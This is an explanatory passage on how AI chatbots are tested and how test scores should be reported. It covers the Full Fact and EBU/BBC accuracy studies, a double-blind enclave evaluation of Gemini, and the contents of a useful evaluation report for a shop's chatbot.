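Developers and providers have an interest in good scores, so outside tests are a useful check. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first in a planned series of reports. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the answers by hand on five criteria:

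| Criterion | What the staff looked for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims that reflect the evidence |
| Transparency | Good sources, and openness about uncertainty |
| Timeliness | Current information, or a warning that it may be out of date |
| Consistency | The same answer over time and across wordings |
| Civic responsibility | Balance on democratic questions, without amplifying misinformation |

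Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, and the chatbot of a shop that sells in several countries might make the same kind of mistake. The chatbots also cited sources inconsistently. In a handful of cases they contradicted earlier answers or, with one model, failed to give a coherent answer.

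Asking a chatbot the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces up to 1,540 answers, enough to detect answers that change from day to day. But 22 questions are too few to show how often the chatbot is wrong in general.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) published a larger test of answers to news questions, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The EBU and BBC define a significant issue as one that "could materially mislead the user".

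| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant issue | 45% |
| Significant sourcing problem | 31% |
| Major accuracy problem | 20% |

ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports the first figure. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* gives the others. Its headline is easy to misread because many of the "errors" were missing or misleading sources, and only a fifth of the answers had major problems with accuracy. Gemini raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

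The study followed a smaller one by the BBC. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports that 45 BBC journalists assessed answers to 100 news questions in December 2024 and found significant issues in 51% of them. In the later study, 37% of answers to BBC-specific questions had significant issues. This suggests that the assistants had improved, but neither figure describes the models of late 2026.

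The broadcasters have a stake in the results, since assistants compete with them for readers and viewers. In its press release, the EBU (2025) called on regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. It also wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis because AI changes quickly. Repeated studies would be more informative if the broadcasters used the same questions and marking rules each time.

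### A secret test of a secret model

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) argue in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that policymakers, researchers and businesses need to be able to trust test scores. Outside testers usually have to send their questions to the provider, which could then add them to its training data, even by accident. The provider could instead give the testers a copy of the model's parameters, but these are among its most valuable secrets. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot meant to avoid both risks.

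Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way. AVERI, a research institute for AI evaluation, used unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software for the exchange, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the testers could not see the model's parameters, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

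The test runs in an enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory so that even the cloud company can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. One side rents the enclave and gains no special power over it except the ability to switch it off.
2. The enclave produces a signed hash of its software. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. Both sides compare it with the hash of the software they expect.
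3. The provider uploads the model, and the tester uploads the prompts.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide parts of its own code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they have agreed should receive it.

In this design, the testers must trust the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company not to collude. In the pilot, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model. Google's services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software, and outsiders could not rebuild every part of that software to check it. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, so the testers could not inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. Trask and colleagues disclose these limits and say that AVERI accepted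 the arrangement. The setup still protected the prompts better than sending them to Google in plain text.

Secrecy solves only part of the problem. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best score. Hiding the prompts would not prevent this, but requiring the tester to publish every result would. A buyer also needs evidence that customers get the same model that was tested in the enclave. The technical report gives no scores, and the prompts concerned dangerous content, so the pilot shows that the procedure works but not how accurate Gemini is.

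The procedure would be excessive for a shop. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computation, but both sides also need lawyers to draw up agreements and engineers to review code.

### Whether scores earn trust

People already trust chatbots a good deal without consulting test results. In September 2025, the consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. Perplexity scored highest. ChatGPT had the second-lowest score, although almost half of the AI users in the organisation's survey used it. People therefore can't be choosing tools mainly for their quality as measured by this test, but the survey doesn't show whether they would switch after seeing the scores.

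People also follow wrong advice. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which says this happens because users overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgment is better than their own. A high published score could reinforce that belief.

Neither source compares people who saw a score with people who did not, so they don't show whether publishing scores increases trust. A score helps customers only if it leads them to rely more on right answers and question more of the wrong ones. An experiment would have to measure both effects, because more trust is not necessarily a good result.

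There is good reason to doubt that a single figure can do this. Suppose that 40 of a shop's 400 test questions are about repairs. The chatbot answers 28 of those correctly, along with 353 of the other 360. It is 95% accurate overall but only 70% accurate on repairs. A customer with a broken pair of headphones who sees "95% accurate" will trust the chatbot too much. The Open Data Institute found a similar risk when it tested models on questions about UK public services. The quality of every model's answers varied widely, with a "long tail" of poor ones.

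The shop could publish separate figures for returns and repairs, but few customers would read them before asking a question. The shop would help customers more by having the chatbot pass repair questions to an employee until its answers improve. Using the figures this way would make the product safer even for customers who never see them.

### What a useful report contains

Buyers and regulators need more detail than customers, because they have to judge whether a figure applies to their own case. A report on the shop's chatbot might contain these entries:

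| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System and version | Chatbot 3.2, with the exact model version, settings, prompt and document collection |
| Date and tester | 2 December 2026; shop staff ran the test and an outside firm checked the labels |
| Questions | 400 from customers' emails in October and November, none of them used to adjust the system |
| Accuracy | 381 correct, 14 wrong, 5 abstentions; 95%, with a margin of error of 2 points |
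| Groundedness | The grader passed 85%; the corrected rate is 92%, with a 95% interval from 83% to 100% |
| Grader | Name, version and instructions; sensitivity 0.90 on 200 good answers and specificity 0.70 on 100 bad ones |
| Human agreement | Two people agreed on 276 of the 300 calibration labels (92%); a third settled the rest |
| Known failures | 10 of 40 repair questions answered wrongly |

Buyers can use the counts to calculate other measures, and the grader's error rates to check the corrected groundedness figure. The source of the questions also matters, because a buyer whose customers mostly ask about repairs should expect an accuracy closer to 70% than to 95%.

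The list of known failures should include a few actual questions and answers, without customers' personal details, so that readers can judge how much harm the mistakes would do. It should also state what the shop has done about each failure and who accepted the remaining risk. EU AI Regulation Decoded recommends recording that person's name and the date of the next review.

The report also needs to state which changes would make its figures out of date. For the shop, these include a new model version, a different prompt and a new returns policy. After any of them, the shop should rerun the test and publish the new results next to the old ones, with a note of what changed.
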